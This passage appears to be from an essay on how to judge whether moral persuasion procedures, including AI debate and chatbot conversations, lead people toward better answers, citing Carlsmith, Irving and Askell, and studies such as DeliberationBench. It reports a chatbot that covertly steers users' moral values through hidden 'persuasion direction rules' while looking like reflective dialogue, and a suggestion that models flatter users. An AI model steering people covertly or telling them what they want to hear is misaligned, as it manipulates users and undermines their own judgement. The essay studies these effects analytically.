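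Carlsmith had long found this view plausible, but he argues that it can't supply an authoritative standard of value without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out. He asks you to imagine a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors in logic, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convince you too. Does your ideal self read it? You might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward you would say that it opened your eyes.

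He considers a test, which he credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, that would count against any process that could have persuaded people of anything. The truth advantage measures something close to this, since the success of a process that works equally well for true and false answers doesn't depend on what it is arguing for.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that might fail this test. It is instructed to ask people why they rated an event as they did, offer a comparison, and invite a small adjustment without saying in which direction. A separate set of "persuasion direction rules" determines which way it steers them. To the user, this would look much like a reflective conversation.

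Carlsmith sees two problems with relying on such a test. First, the usual reason for distrusting a process that can persuade people of anything is that its results don't correlate with the truth, but on this view there is no independent truth for them to correlate with. Second, some messages may hijack people *because* of their content, as the novel might, so a process can pass the test and still be a kind of brainwashing. Asking the idealised person whether she approves of the process doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

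An idealizing subjectivist can still use the quiz results to choose a process for correcting factual mistakes like Alfred's. She can also use them more broadly if she wants to form her own values by the standards that work on factual questions. The result on factory farming is then evidence about where the listeners' own values lead, and listeners with different values could reach a different conclusion without either group being mistaken.

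*Expressivists* think that calling something wrong mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. Many still talk about moral truth. In Simon Blackburn's version, saying "it's true that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to saying that cruelty is wrong. On this view, if you say that a procedure moves people toward the moral truth, you are saying that it moves them toward attitudes you share. The quiz can't show that, but it can show whether the procedure helps people notice false beliefs and contradictions, which expressivists also regard as good grounds for changing an attitude. They would find the odds calculation harder to use, because it isn't clear what it means to be 75% sure that something is wrong if the judgement expresses disapproval.

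### Substitutes for an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can test other things that a good procedure ought to do.

**Responding to argument strength.** They can check whether strong moral arguments persuade more people than weak ones, as Paxton and colleagues did. This tests directly whether people respond to reasons, but it doesn't show which conclusion is right. Listeners who respond perfectly to strength will follow whichever side has the better arguments in the experiment, and the best argument for the other side may be one nobody has thought of yet. The test also needs independent ratings of strength, which can be hard to interpret. In the 2025 debates, for example, the better-rated arguments tended to lose.

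One test of a procedure is whether it reaches the same verdict whichever side speaks first. Language models often fail this test. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed the models' ranking of moral principles, or made it inconsistent, in 26 of 30 sets of choices. People show similar order effects. In the 2025 debates, when the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

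Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models discuss 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. When pairs of models answered simultaneously and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily conformed to earlier verdicts. A test using only one of these formats would have made it look either very stubborn or very compliant.

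How often a procedure's verdicts change when the order is reversed limits both how accurate and how inaccurate it can be. Suppose there are two possible answers, and reversing the order changes the verdict on 14.3% of questions. On those questions, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy across both orders must be between 7% and 93%. If only 6.6% of verdicts change, the range widens to between 3% and 97%.

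These two rates come from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model was trained with its own rewards to argue about moral questions. After training, it was less likely to reverse its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, but a listener who never changes her mind would pass this order test perfectly. When the model heard the same conflict from both sides, it was still almost as likely to side with whoever was telling the story (44.0%, compared with 45.3% before training).

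Carlsmith raises a similar problem for idealised judgement. The order in which someone reads books or has experiences may affect which values she ends up with, even if she eventually reads and experiences everything. He allows that different routes may converge, but nobody knows whether they do. If two options are equally good, though, an answer that depends on the order does no harm.

Researchers can randomly assign equally capable persuaders to each side, which prevents one side from winning because it had the better speaker, but this doesn't make the two sides equally easy to argue. One side may match what listeners already think, or have more facts that sound relevant, without being right.

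A language model may also argue less well against its own view, as models do on factual questions. Using several models might not help, because their biases may be similar. One safeguard is to test pairs of models that disagree on the question and have each argue both sides. If the same side wins whichever model defends it, the persuaders' beliefs can't explain the result, though the listeners' beliefs still could.

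Researchers could test a procedure on a moral question that now seems settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. They could treat the view nearly everyone now holds as the correct answer and see whether the procedure persuades people of it more easily than of the opposite. But this assumes the answer, and a researcher in a slaveholding society might have marked slavery as acceptable and then concluded that a procedure favouring the abolitionists was biased toward falsehood.

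A realist could reply that scientists also calibrate instruments against accepted results, some of which turn out to be wrong. But scientists can check those results against new observations. Our confidence about slavery comes partly from centuries of argument, so the answer key partly records which arguments have persuaded people. Questions settled by argument are also the ones on which one side was much more persuasive, so the truth advantage will probably be larger on them than on open questions.

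Such questions are more useful for ruling procedures out. If a procedure won people over to slavery as easily as to its abolition, hardly anyone would trust it on factory farming. Passing is much weaker evidence, because almost every modern listener already knows the accepted answer and has heard the arguments for it. Different moral theories also agree about slavery, so passing doesn't show whether the procedure would favour the right theory where they disagree.

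Irving and Askell suggest an answer key that assumes less. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. We don't know which applicants deserved a call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. Researchers could add a debate and see whether it made judges less sensitive to names. This test still assumes a moral view, but a narrow one that people on both sides of most hiring disputes share.

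### Using a trusted procedure as the standard

People might agree on a fair way of reaching answers even when they disagree about which answers are right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses *deliberative polls* as its standard. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

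The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate policy, voting and AI chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans rate some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six language models. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest to chat about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so the experiment measures how ordinary discussion with a model affects people's opinions.

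On average, opinions moved in similar directions to those in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the AI proposals (p = 0.01), and the researchers found none in the group that chatted about travel. This is evidence that the content of the conversations mattered, which is especially useful because half of the topics were about chatbots, and merely using one might have changed people's minds.

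But the models didn't reproduce every effect of deliberation. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but barely changed after conversations with the models. The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points after conversations with the models, although that rise was not significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do.

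The six models also had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment. We would expect this if the models gave people the same good information, but also if they shared the same biases.

Agreement with deliberative polls is evidence of good judgement only to the extent that the polls lead people to better answers. Suppose that the polls move people toward the better answer on 70% of proposals, and that a model moves people in the same direction as the polls 70% of the time, equally often whether the polls are right or wrong. The model then moves people toward the better answer on 58% of proposals, made up of the 49% where it agrees with the polls and they are right and the 9% where it disagrees with them and they are wrong.

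Nobody knows the first of these figures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. They also say that a model could sometimes be a better influence than a poll, so developers shouldn't train models simply to match the polls.

How suitable the standard seems depends on your view of morality. A realist needs some reason to think that deliberative polls track the truth. Someone who identifies right answers with idealised judgement might regard a poll as a rough version of the ideal process, though its participants have only a short time for discussion and are far from fully informed. For governments that must decide despite disagreement, it may be enough that most citizens accept the procedure as fair, whether or not it finds the truth.

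People can also decline to use a procedure on some questions. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to survive even ideal reflection, and expect people to judge well on some subjects and poorly on others. They suggest that an AI system facing such a disagreement should look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the matter for people to deliberate further.
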